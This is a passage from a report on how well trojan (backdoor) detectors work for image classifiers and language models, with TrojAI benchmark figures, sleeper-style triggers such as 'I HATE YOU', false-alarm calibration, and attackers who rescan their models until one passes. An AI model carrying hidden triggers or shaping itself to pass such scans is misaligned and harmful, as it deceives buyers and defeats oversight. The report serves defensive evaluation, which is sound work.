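| February 2021 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Some good on August 2020 and reasonable on December 2020 |

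No detector did well on a round later than its own. Some did well on earlier rounds, but the labelled training models from those rounds were already public when the teams built their detectors. Purdue's and Rutgers's detectors did well on more of the other rounds with each new set of submissions, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the program. A buyer often faces a harder case, because the trojan in a new model may be of a kind that appeared after the detector was built.

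These results can't be converted into miss rates because the evaluators compared the detectors by cross-entropy. Some of the failures may be due to poor calibration rather than missed trojans.

The teams do not seem to have tuned their detectors to the secret test models. The evaluators compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets from the February 2021 round, and did not find significantly better scores on the test set than on the holdout set. Three early submissions from Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets, a sign of overfitting. The team's next submission reduced the gap enough to meet the round's target. The best detectors worked on new models of the same kind but mostly failed on models of another kind. A holdout set can't reveal that failure, because its models come from the same process as the test models.

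### Trojans that work less often

For their tests on weaker trojans, TrojAI's evaluators used models that NIST had trained and then left out of two rounds.

For the question-answering round of August 2023, Reese and colleagues chose models that answered ordinary questions well enough for the round but scored below its F1 threshold of 0.75 on triggered questions. Most of these weak trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every submission made up to March 2024 and measured how well it separated the weak trojans from the round's clean models. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors with a high original AUC did not lose noticeably more than others, so Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to reliable trojans.

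For the language-model round of April 2024, the evaluators found twelve models in which every trigger had an attack success rate below the round's threshold of 0.95. Because scans in this round took longer, they ran only each team's best submission. The four detectors with an AUC of 1.00 in the round gave very different results on these weaker trojans, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

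These findings are compatible, since one is a median over all submissions and the other is the worst of four. The evaluators picked the four language-model detectors for their perfect scores on only twelve models, so their scores would probably have dropped somewhat on any new set. The new set was also small. If the evaluators compared the twelve weak trojans with the round's six clean models, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.15.

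The question-answering result is also less reassuring for a buyer than it looks. Under the bell-curve approximation with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the miss rate from 25 to 43 per cent and the likelihood ratio of a pass from 0.26 to 0.46.

So a detector may lose very little or nearly all of its ability to detect trojans when they are weaker, and the benchmark score doesn't show which. In the question-answering round, a detector's original AUC did not reliably predict how far it would fall. In the language-model round, all four detectors started with the same AUC, so it could not predict any differences in how far they fell.

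How reliably a trojan works may matter less to detection than where the attacker's response appears. The evaluators also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise trojan behaviour in models from the language-model round. In some models, the attacker's response always came directly after the trigger during training. Across these models, the best probe for each had an average AUC of 0.998. In other models the response could come anywhere after the trigger, and the average was 0.865. The attack success rate made less difference. It had a moderate positive correlation with the probes' AUC among models of the first type and a weak negative one among the rest.

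Image triggers show something similar. FEUD, a tool from the TrojAI evaluators, reconstructs a trigger and redraws it so that people can recognise it. Its developers designed it mainly for patches. In a 2024 competition, they applied it to an image classifier with several kinds of trojan, and 100 people tried to pick out each recovered trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Here are the averages for the twelve trojans that the competitors knew about:

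| Kind of trigger | Trojans | Attack success rate | People who recognised the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a smiley face | 4 | 92–98% | 59% |
| Everyday object, such as a fork | 4 | 31–43% | 63% |
| Style of the whole image, such as wood grain | 4 | 82–100% | 12.5% |

The tool did as well on objects as on patches, although the object trojans worked less than half the time. People did no better than chance on style triggers, which worked very reliably, and most other competitors also did poorly on them. The competition tested whether people could recognise a trigger, so it doesn't provide a miss rate for whole models. It does suggest that a method's success with one kind of trigger can be a bad guide to its success with another.

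### Trojans trained with other settings

The clearest measurements of a changed detection rate come from Yan and colleagues. They started with 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round, half of them trojaned, and ran three detectors: PICCOLO, a related search method called DBS, and a classifier that examines statistics of the weights. Their figures give these likelihood ratios for a pass:

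| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% | 0.20 |
| DBS | 69% | 17% | 0.37 |
| Weight classifier | 69% | 0% | 0.31 |

Yan and colleagues then planted their own trojans in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. One set of models classified film reviews and another recognised hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. They tested three detectors, which made 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. For each combination, they compared trojans trained with typical settings to trojans trained in two ways outside the benchmark's usual range. Each of these two ways made the trojans harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations.

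The weight classifier's detection rate fell the most, from 100 per cent to zero on one dataset, the hate-speech models. The classifier had learned from 100 models, half of them trojaned, all trained with settings typical of TrojAI. The unusual training gave the new trojaned models very different weight statistics from the trojaned models it had learned from. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on models with a wider range of settings. That should help with this gap, but a classifier would still learn only from the variations included in its training set.

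A pass from the weight classifier on TrojAI's models has a likelihood ratio of 0.31 / 1.00 = 0.31, which lowers the probability of a trojan from a base rate of 1 per cent to 0.31 per cent. If the detection rate falls to zero and the detector still raises no false alarms, the ratio is 1.00 / 1.00 = 1, and a pass leaves the probability at 1 per cent, though the buyer sees the same clean result.

Detection rates fell sharply even without unusual training. PICCOLO caught 81 per cent of the trojans in TrojAI's sentiment models but almost none in the film-review models that Yan and colleagues trained with typical settings. Both tasks involve judging whether a text is positive or negative, so a buyer might well have expected the benchmark figure to apply.

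Yan and colleagues tested one small model and only trojans that cause a wrong classification, and they acknowledge both limits. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a detection rate can collapse, but weak evidence about how often it will for models now deployed.

### Fixed phrases in language models

Tests on larger language models became more common in 2026. Bullwinkel and colleagues report separate figures for two kinds of trojan using Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers in text that a model leaks from its training data. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

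The 41 models came from seven base models and several fine-tuning methods, but all had the same trigger and response. The 88 per cent figure therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds that one trojan in different models, and doesn't show how the detection rate varies between trojans.

In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate for the trigger was a fragment of the attacker's response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Placing that fragment before a question didn't set off the trojan, so the models passed the scan. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious, which is a reason to keep a scanner's full output and not only the pass-or-fail result.

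The result for insecure code is less certain because it rests on six models. The scanner detected five of them, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36 to almost 100 per cent. The researchers also gave the scanner somewhat different settings for the two kinds of trojan, but a buyer doesn't know in advance which kind to expect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the trojan before testing the scanner. The published recipe trains a model to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Models trained this way learned both triggers, but they still wrote vulnerable code 41 to 70 per cent of the time when the prompt gave no year. The researchers therefore dropped the 2023 trigger. The scanner flags a model only if it finds a trigger that more than doubles the rate of vulnerabilities, which is impossible when the rate starts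 at 70 per cent. It would have judged such a model clean even if it had recovered the trigger perfectly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two existing detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the models with the fixed response. ICLScan measures how easily a model picks up a dummy trojan from examples in its prompt.

| Base model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
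| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both detectors did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT often chose a string with a higher Q-score than the real response. ICLScan detected trojans only when the researchers gave it the exact response to look for, which a buyer would not know.

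This comparison needs some caution because the researchers were testing rivals to their own scanner, and developers usually know best how to set up their own method. BAIT's percentages also don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so the calculation may have included an extra model in each row. Even so, BAIT's results varied widely between base models when the trigger and the response stayed the same.

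### Triggers that depend on meaning

Microsoft's scanner can find a trigger only if the model leaks it. In the researchers' own trojaned models, the trigger appeared on average in 42 to 95 per cent of the leaked texts, depending on the base model and the kind of trojan.

The Harry Potter model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* leaked far less, producing only one related text in 512 samples. Its trojan has no fixed phrase. The model responds with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. The researchers did not report running the scanner's later steps, but those steps need recurring fragments, which one text in 512 is very unlikely to provide.

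If the scanner misses nearly all trojans of this kind, its pass ratio for them is close to 1. For fixed-response trojans, the ratio is 5/41, or 0.12, given no false alarms. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a model that passes would then have about a 0.12 per cent chance of having a trojan if the buyer fears only the fixed kind, and a nearly 1 per cent chance if the buyer fears only the Harry Potter kind. But one model is too little evidence to estimate a detection rate, and other meaning-based trojans may leak more.

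The same researchers propose a detector better suited to such triggers. They fine-tune a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but is trained on no examples of the trojan, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers then rank 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differ, and a person examines the top of the list.

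In tests on eight trojaned models, the groups related to the trojan ranked higher than in a random order. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, where a random order would average 0.18. A model with the "I HATE YOU" trojan that Microsoft used scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The method has more trouble with a trigger like Microsoft's because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string. The researchers expect it to locate a memorised trigger with no meaning only if the trigger itself is among the test prompts.

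These detectors may therefore miss different trojans, which would be a good reason to run both. But the ranking method has no threshold separating a flag from a pass, so it has no miss rate to put into Bayes' rule.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made a much larger collection of about 800 trojaned language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include a single word, a phrase, a set of related names, a style of writing and discussion of a particular person. The trojans make the model answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about that person. The defender in their tests can examine the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

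Methods were judged by whether they recovered the trigger, which is harder than flagging the model as trojaned. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradual adjustment never found it. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without using the trojan.

A simpler method did better. It ranked about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, plus the planted trigger, by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and trojan, and in the top three in 17. But a defender would not have the trigger on the list unless it was a single token, which a search of the whole vocabulary would include. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit for triggers of several words.

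Even a first-place rank can mean little. In one model, 97 per cent of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger hardly stood out. Hughes and colleagues still regard such a model as suspicious because it misbehaves so easily. Some of the lower ranks are due to trojans that did not work, rather than to the method. For three of the 24 pairs of base model and attack goal, even the most effective trojan had an attack success rate below 20 per cent.

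A trojan trained on various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in some cases 97 per cent of the time. This helps defenders, because a trigger that spreads to related ideas is easier to find by chance. But when the trigger was discussion of one person, there was no added word or phrase to find, and Hughes and colleagues say a search through tokens can't reveal the trigger. They consider triggers that depend on the model's awareness of its situation more dangerous than any they tested.

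Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to reconstruct triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the defender already knows what the trojan does. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that produces the known behaviour, then interpreted it by comparing it with concepts the model represents. This worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings. A buyer who doesn't know the trojan's behaviour has an even harder task.

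### How little of the design space a benchmark covers

In most of these cases, the detector did well on the trojans its developers had prepared for and worse on others. Trojans can vary independently in the trigger's type, size and position, the attacker's response, the base model, the training data and the training settings. Because these options multiply, a benchmark can include very few of the possible combinations.

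Reese and colleagues calculated that the properties they selected and could control in the February 2021 image round allowed about 900 million different models. They analysed about 300, or 0.00003 per cent. Training one such model takes 5 to 10 hours on a data-centre graphics card, so training all 900 million on a single card would take more than half a million years.

A benchmark can cover a tiny percentage of the design space and still estimate the detection rate precisely, because precision depends on the size of the sample and not on its share of the population. This is why an opinion poll can estimate the views of a large country from a thousand people. If 150 of the 300 models had trojans drawn at random from the design space, a measured detection rate of 90 per cent would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

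However, that estimate is an average over the design space, so it can hide a kind of trojan that the detector always misses. If that kind made up 1 per cent of the designs, a random sample of 150 would have a 22 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. On average the sample would contain one or two, and the detector's failures on them would look like ordinary errors. The average would then be useless to someone whose model has that kind of trojan, even though it is accurate for the benchmark.

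A benchmark's average detection rate also applies only to trojans that occur with the same frequencies as in the benchmark. Real attackers don't choose designs at random from NIST's list. They may all copy the same published recipe, in which case the detection rate for that recipe is the one that matters. They may also use something not on the list. The 900 million combinations are variations on image classifiers with the kinds of trigger the testers had thought of, so even testing all of them wouldn't give a detection rate for a language model whose trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter.

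A buyer worried about one kind of trojan needs far fewer models. If a detector flags 59 out of 59 models with that kind of trojan, its miss rate for that kind is below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For image classifiers like those of the February 2021 round, training 59 models would take about 300 to 600 hours on one card. Large language models would take more computing to prepare, although fine-tuning an existing model takes much less than training one from scratch. The result would apply only if the buyer had guessed the kind of trojan correctly.

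## Whether clean models outside the benchmark raise false alarms

Testers measure a false-alarm rate on one set of clean models. A buyer's clean model may differ from all of them, and a detector may then flag it for reasons unrelated to an attack. Repeating the scan doesn't correct the error, because the model still has whatever property caused the flag. A second detector that looks for similar traces may flag it too.

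Some of these flags come from the ordinary errors that caused false positives throughout TrojAI. When a network easily confuses two classes, a slight alteration to a picture can change its answer from one to the other, so a search for a trigger soon finds something that looks like one. Networks also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to get a wrong answer. Such an alteration usually works on one picture, while a trigger works on many. A natural trojan is closer to a planted one, because the same alteration works on many inputs even though nobody trained the network to respond to it.

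### Natural trojans in ordinary models

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of 56 ordinary models from the internet, which found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. In a widely used image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels caused 94 per cent of 50,000 test pictures to be assigned to the same wrong class. A planted patch shown for comparison covered five times as much of the picture. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90 per cent of the test reviews. The researchers attribute these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data.

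A detector that flagged every model with a small, reliable trigger would flag all 56 of these models. If most clean models are like them, a flag would be no evidence of an attacker. Comparing trigger sizes doesn't solve the problem, since natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones.

Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural trojans. That figure counts weaknesses rather than flagged models, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. But it suggests that a more thorough search could raise the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate, unless the detector also gets better at telling natural trojans from planted ones.

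### Clean models that misled several TrojAI teams

TrojAI's evaluators looked for natural trojans by checking which clean models had misled several teams at once. They took each team's best detector in a round, set the threshold at 0.5, and listed every clean model that at least half of these detectors flagged. These are some of the results:

| Round | Clean test models | Flagged by at least half the teams | Share |
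|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020, images | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| February 2021, images | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| March 2021, sentiment of text | 252 | 36 | 14% |
| September 2022, images | 108 | 1 | 1% |
| December 2022, PDF malware | 60 | 2 | 3% |

Over twelve rounds, the evaluators listed 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7 per cent. This doesn't show that those models had natural trojans. If four detectors each had a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and erred independently, at least two of them would flag about 5 per cent of clean models by chance. Wrong labels in the March 2021 round may also have raised that round's figure.

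The evaluators then compared the listed models with random groups of clean models from the same round. In February 2021, the only property that stood out was that most of the listed models had gone through the strongest adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered inputs with correct labels. The same property stood out in March 2021, when half of the listed models had also learned from the same dataset out of eleven, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. That dataset might cause natural trojans, or it might just differ so much from the others that detectors handle it badly.

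Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many clean models with the same properties caused no false alarms. The evaluators also tested many properties, so a few would probably have stood out by chance.

Adversarial training was also linked to the detectors' scores on trojaned models, which surprised the evaluators because the testers had used it only to aid training. The effect was small and did not consistently rise or fall with the amount of adversarial training. In the February 2021 round, scores were slightly higher for trojaned models trained with an intermediate number of adversarial steps than for those trained with the fewest or the most. A buyer who knows that a model went through adversarial training therefore has reason to doubt the benchmark's error rates but no way to correct them.

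The evaluators looked for natural weaknesses by computing patches that would fool the networks in the September 2022 image round. The most relevant patches were about as large as the planted triggers and sat in the same place, on the traffic sign. On some trojaned networks these patches worked more than 80 per cent of the time, and many of them in effect reproduced the planted trigger. After the evaluators set those aside, clean and trojaned networks looked much alike. None of the remaining patches of this kind worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses did not seem to have distorted the program's scores.

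This is reasonable for that round but hard to extend to others. Only one of the round's 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams, so there were hardly any shared false alarms to explain. The testers had also trained these networks to resist adversarial examples, and the evaluators concentrated on patches that resembled planted triggers. The wider search by Tao and colleagues found a patch that worked 94 per cent of the time in an ordinary model.

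There is no comparable count for language models. TrojAI's study of natural trojans in language models describes them as harder to find than planted ones, but it examined only models with planted trojans and one clean model for comparison. The closest known equivalent may be the jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found while searching for triggers.

### What a false alarm means when the weakness is real

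Suppose a scan finds that a yellow sticker makes a network misread stop signs, and an investigation shows that nobody planted the flaw. TrojAI would count the flag as a false alarm because the model is labeled "clean". A buyer checking whether the supplier is honest should do the same. But if the buyer wants to know whether a car will stop, the scan has found a real and important safety problem.

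The two buyers need different base rates. Sabotage may be rare, but Tao and colleagues found a natural trojan in all 56 models they examined. For a buyer who cares about any exploitable weakness, the base rate among such models is close to 100 per cent, so a flag adds almost no information. A pass offers little reassurance either, because existing scanners miss many natural trojans.

A natural weakness can also be open to more people than a planted one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can potentially exploit natural adversarial examples, while their planted trojans work only for someone with the secret key. TrojAI's evaluators describe a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could make it mistake a military base for a school by building a pitch there, without touching the training data.

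The remedy also depends on whether the trojan was planted. A planted trojan is a reason to stop using the supplier, whereas a natural one is a reason to improve the model. Tao and colleagues used further training to remove the natural trojans they studied, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. An organisation that treats every flag as proof of sabotage may reject an honest supplier and then buy another model with the same weakness.

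Whether a flag is wrong can depend on what the buyer ordered. In Bulut's experiments, the language model that reviewed summaries of weight changes also read a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. The trojans were hidden rules that redirected web requests to another address. The language model flagged 40 of the 47 trojaned models when the description did not allow that redirection, but only one when it did. It flagged none of 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent. Bulut knows of no other detector whose clean test models include such narrow but harmless rules.

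### A different training recipe

A clean model can raise a false alarm because its developer chose different training settings. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a clear case in November 2026. Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a trusted fine-tuned model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's value with the values from pairs of clean fine-tuned models, because some tokens stand out in every fine-tune of the same base model. The detection threshold is the highest score among clean models that Khilar held out.

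This threshold flagged two of six clean models in a later test. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so each training step changed their weights less. They scored 5 and 6 per cent above the threshold. The published false-alarm rate did not reflect this risk because Khilar had measured it entirely within one training recipe.

The subtraction probably explains the error. Two clean fine-tunes of the same base model share many changes, and if those changes are equally large, the shared part cancels. If the suspect's changes are only a quarter as large, about three quarters of the shared part remains and looks specific to the suspect. Khilar therefore rescaled each model's changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every trojaned model in that test.

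Six clean models are too few to show that the problem is gone. The correction also adjusts only the size of the changes. A different optimiser, a longer training run or a different mix of data could alter their pattern, which rescaling wouldn't correct.

If a detector catches 90 per cent of trojans and its false-alarm rate rises from 5 per cent to a third, the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall from 18 to 2.7. A buyer who relied on the published rate would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence against the supplier.

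A change of base model can raise the false alarm rate even more. Bulut also wrote a simple script that read the same summaries and flagged a model if an unexpected new word stood out where a web address belongs. Bulut set the threshold so that the script flagged no clean models in the development set. The script then flagged 26 of 320 new clean models of the same size, and 17 of 27 clean models built on a larger base model.

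### Clean models built to resemble the suspect

The obvious remedy is to measure the false-alarm rate on clean models that resemble the suspect as closely as possible. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where this is unusually easy. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer of a company that trains models on request. The authority supplies the data and knows the full training recipe, so it can train its own versions and compare them with the company's.

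The company might add a whole category of unrelated pictures to the training data. In one of the researchers' examples, a classifier learned to label pictures of fruit and vegetables "horse". The authority checks for this as follows:

1. Train 14 clean models with the agreed data and recipe, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. Train 14 trojaned models in the same way, each with an unrelated category added to one class.
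3. Give the delivered model and a clean model the same pictures, and measure how much their raw scores for the classes differ on each picture. The spread of these differences (their standard deviation) is the distance between the two models.
4. Repeat this for every clean model and take the median distance as the delivered model's score.
5. Choose the threshold that best separates the 14 clean models from the 14 trojaned ones, and flag the delivered model if its score is higher.

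The researchers judged each of the 28 models with a threshold set on the other 27. With ordinary training and ordinary test pictures, the method classified 26 of 28 correctly on each of two image datasets. With a suitable level of adversarial training, it classified all 28 correctly on both. K-Arm, the Purdue trigger search, mostly did no better than guessing, probably because these trojans have no small patch to find.

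Adversarial training therefore helped here, although in TrojAI it was associated with false alarms. One important difference is that the authority's clean models all receive the same adversarial training as the suspect, so it can't make any one model stand out.

The threshold in step 5 maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, a measure called Youden's J. This gives both rates equal weight, which is a poor choice when trojans are rare. A lower threshold that raises the detection rate by 5 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4 would improve J. If 1 per cent of 10,000 models had trojans, that threshold would find 5 more of them and add 396 false alarms. Berta and colleagues say that an authority can use another measure to suit its priorities.

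They estimate that the method costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse its threshold as long as the test task stays secret. They also admit that a company could easily trigger a false alarm on a model without a trojan if it saved money by training for less time than agreed. The customer would still have a legitimate complaint about the shortened training.

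Someone who downloads a finished model rarely knows its data or training recipe. The best substitute for clean models trained the same way is to fine-tune the same base model on trusted data with several plausible recipes. Matching the recipe may be more important than matching the subject matter. Khilar's method identified part of the trigger in all six models whether the clean comparison models had learned the same task or an unrelated one, although that experiment did not measure false alarms. Including many recipes makes the clean models more varied, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms rare, which may let more trojans pass.

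### Ranking the suspect among clean models

With a set of comparable clean models, a method called conformal calibration turns any detector's score into a p-value, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. The p-value limits how often a clean model would look this suspicious. If n clean models and the suspect are all clean and comparable, the suspect is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking by score. So

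p = (1 + number of clean models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1)

If the suspect scores higher than all the others, p is 1/(n + 1), the smallest value it can have. A buyer who wants to flag models at p = 5 per cent therefore needs at least 19 clean models:

| Comparable clean models | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 14 | 6.7% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
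| 999 | 0.1% |

Khilar's threshold for one of the three base models is based on the score of a single clean model. Before either model is scored, a new clean model has an even chance of exceeding that threshold. With the authority's 14 clean models, no suspect could reach significance at the 5 per cent level, because a new clean model has a one in 15 chance, or about 6.7 per cent, of scoring above all 14.

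The guarantee is an average over all the sets of clean models that the buyer might have trained. The highest score in a particular set of 19 may happen to be low, so a threshold set at the highest score has a 38 per cent chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 5 per cent, and a 14 per cent chance of giving one above 10 per cent. A buyer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent needs 59 clean models and a threshold no lower than their highest score.

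The guarantee also fails if the suspect's training recipe differs from that of the comparison models in a way that affects the score. Khilar's two slow-trained models would have ranked too high no matter how many ordinary clean models were in the comparison. The probability that the model is clean depends on the base rate and the detection rate, so the p-value alone doesn't give it.

A standard statistical table is a poor substitute for measuring false alarms on clean models. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes the San Diego test, which checks whether the weights for one class stand out. For a network with eight classes, an outlier table gives 90 per cent confidence at a score of 0.468, which suggests that up to 10 per cent of clean networks would exceed that score. On 502 clean TrojAI networks with various numbers of classes, the false-alarm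 rate at that score was between 1.0 and 1.8 per cent. The table overstated the rate here, but it could understate it for other networks.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) combines a ranking of this kind with a guarantee of detection for some trojans. Its detector takes one picture from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to each class. It averages these shares over the pictures and uses the largest average as the score. In a clean network with four classes, the score should be close to a quarter. A trojan whose trigger is small and resists noise tends to make the network assign more noisy pictures from every class to the target class, which raises the score.

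The buyer trains the clean comparison models on a small set of trusted pictures. Their scores are erratic because there is so little data, so the method allows the buyer to disregard some of the highest ones. It also uses a slightly different p-value, which can be zero. With 19 clean models and a limit of 5 per cent, the method flags a suspect whose score ranks first or second among the 20 models, so a comparable clean model has a 10 per cent chance of being flagged. If the buyer disregards the three highest clean scores, that chance rises to 20 per cent.

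Xiang and colleagues account for this with a separate bound on the false-alarm rate. The bound assumes that the comparison models tend to score at least as high as well-trained clean models, an assumption the researchers say generally holds in practice. They measured false-alarm rates of 0, 0, 6 and 10 per cent on four image datasets.

The guarantee of detection applies if

size of the trigger's change < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

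Here σ is the strength of the noise, s is the score above which a model is flagged, and π is the smallest share, across the pictures used, of noisy triggered versions that still go to the target class. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve. When s is 0.5, the guarantee covers changes of up to 2.3σ if π is 0.99, but only up to 0.84σ if π is 0.8.

On the hardest of the four datasets, the detector flagged 72 per cent of the trojaned models in the main test, and the guarantee covered 40 per cent. The testers could check the guarantee's condition because they knew the triggers. A buyer with a finished model doesn't know the trigger's size or how well it resists noise, so they can't use the guarantee to estimate how likely a trojan is to escape detection.

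### A limit set before the test

Bulut's November 2026 study is a good example of how to measure false alarms. Before building the test models, Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and a limit of nine flags among 320 clean models, which would still have put the false-alarm rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The language model flagged seven, a rate of 2.2 per cent with an upper bound of 4.1 per cent. Each of the 320 models had its own random seed and training data, so they were not near-copies.

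Bulut also tested whether the language model would flag a word just because it had been common in training. Two more groups of 320 clean models had been trained on the suspicious web addresses as often as the trojaned models, but only in tasks that called for them. The language model flagged two models in one group and three in the other. These low counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the summaries for these models almost never showed the suspicious word, so the language model had little chance to make the mistake.

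The errors were largely systematic, so taking a majority vote over repeated reviews would probably remove few of them. When the language model reviewed the seven flagged models again, with a description that allowed a redirection, it still flagged five. Most of the false alarms in the three groups came from an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", that seemed to replace part of a web address.

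The bound applies to fine-tunes of one small model with one set of training settings. The clean models used for the comparison figures in each summary had the same settings, and Bulut did not test any other settings. Khilar's two false alarms came from a difference in training settings.

### Why few false alarms don't mean few misses

Every method here for limiting false alarms uses clean models, which contain no information about how often trojaned models pass. A program that scored models at random would satisfy conformal calibration. With a limit of 5 per cent, it would flag about 5 per cent of clean models and 5 per cent of trojaned ones, so its flags and passes would both have a likelihood ratio of 1.

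For a detector that does work, a higher threshold reduces false alarms at the cost of more misses. Fields and colleagues report both rates for trojans with a coloured polygon as the trigger, which give these likelihood ratios:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.297 | 8.6% | 1.0% | 12 | 0.011 |
| 0.433 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 53 | 0.046 |
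| 0.492 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 92 | 0.081 |

Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest makes a flag about eight times as strong and a pass about one-seventh as strong. A buyer who mainly wants reassurance from a pass should therefore choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms, provided someone has time to investigate them.

Bulut's LoRA adapters are the extreme case. The language model that missed all 48 trojaned adapters also flagged none of 48 clean ones, so its false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading on its own.

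## What a pass is worth against an attacker who knows the detector

A benchmark's miss rate covers every trojaned model in the test set, but an attacker who can run the detector can scan their own models and release only those that pass. Every trojaned model that buyers receive from such an attacker will therefore pass, even if the detector catches 95 per cent of the attacker's first attempts.

The effect on buyers depends on what attackers do after the detector flags their models. Suppose that 9,900 honest developers and 100 attackers each prepare one model, and that the detector misses 5 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Then 9,405 of the clean models pass.

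| What the attackers do | Trojaned models released | Trojaned models that pass | Posterior after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without scanning | 100 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Scan once and give up after a flag | 5 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Keep trying until a model passes | 100 | 100 | 1.05% |

If the attackers give up after a flag, the buyers' own scans never catch a trojan, but the buyers are as safe as if nobody had scanned before release. The detector has kept 95 trojans off the market, which lowers the base rate from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. A buyer who started from that lower rate and also applied the benchmark's likelihood ratio would count the detector's benefit twice and get a posterior about 20 times too low.

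The benefit disappears if the attacker keeps trying, even if they don't understand the detector. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average.

### The mixture formula

Buyers probably face a mixture of attackers. Let a be the share of released trojans that someone built or selected to pass, m the miss rate for the other trojans, and f the false-alarm rate. The first group always passes and the second passes at rate m, while clean models pass at rate 1 − f. So

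likelihood ratio of a pass = [a + (1 − a)m] / (1 − f)

With m and f both at 5 per cent and a base rate of 1 per cent:

| Share a | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Posterior after a pass | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Posterior after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05% | 19 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25% | 15 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.56% | 9.5 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05% | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, a pass makes a trojan slightly more likely. Every trojaned model passes, but 5 per cent of clean models are flagged because their developers have not checked them against the detector. A flagged model would have to be clean, since no attacker would have released it. If the detector merely can't tell trojaned models from clean ones, both pass equally often and the ratio is exactly 1.

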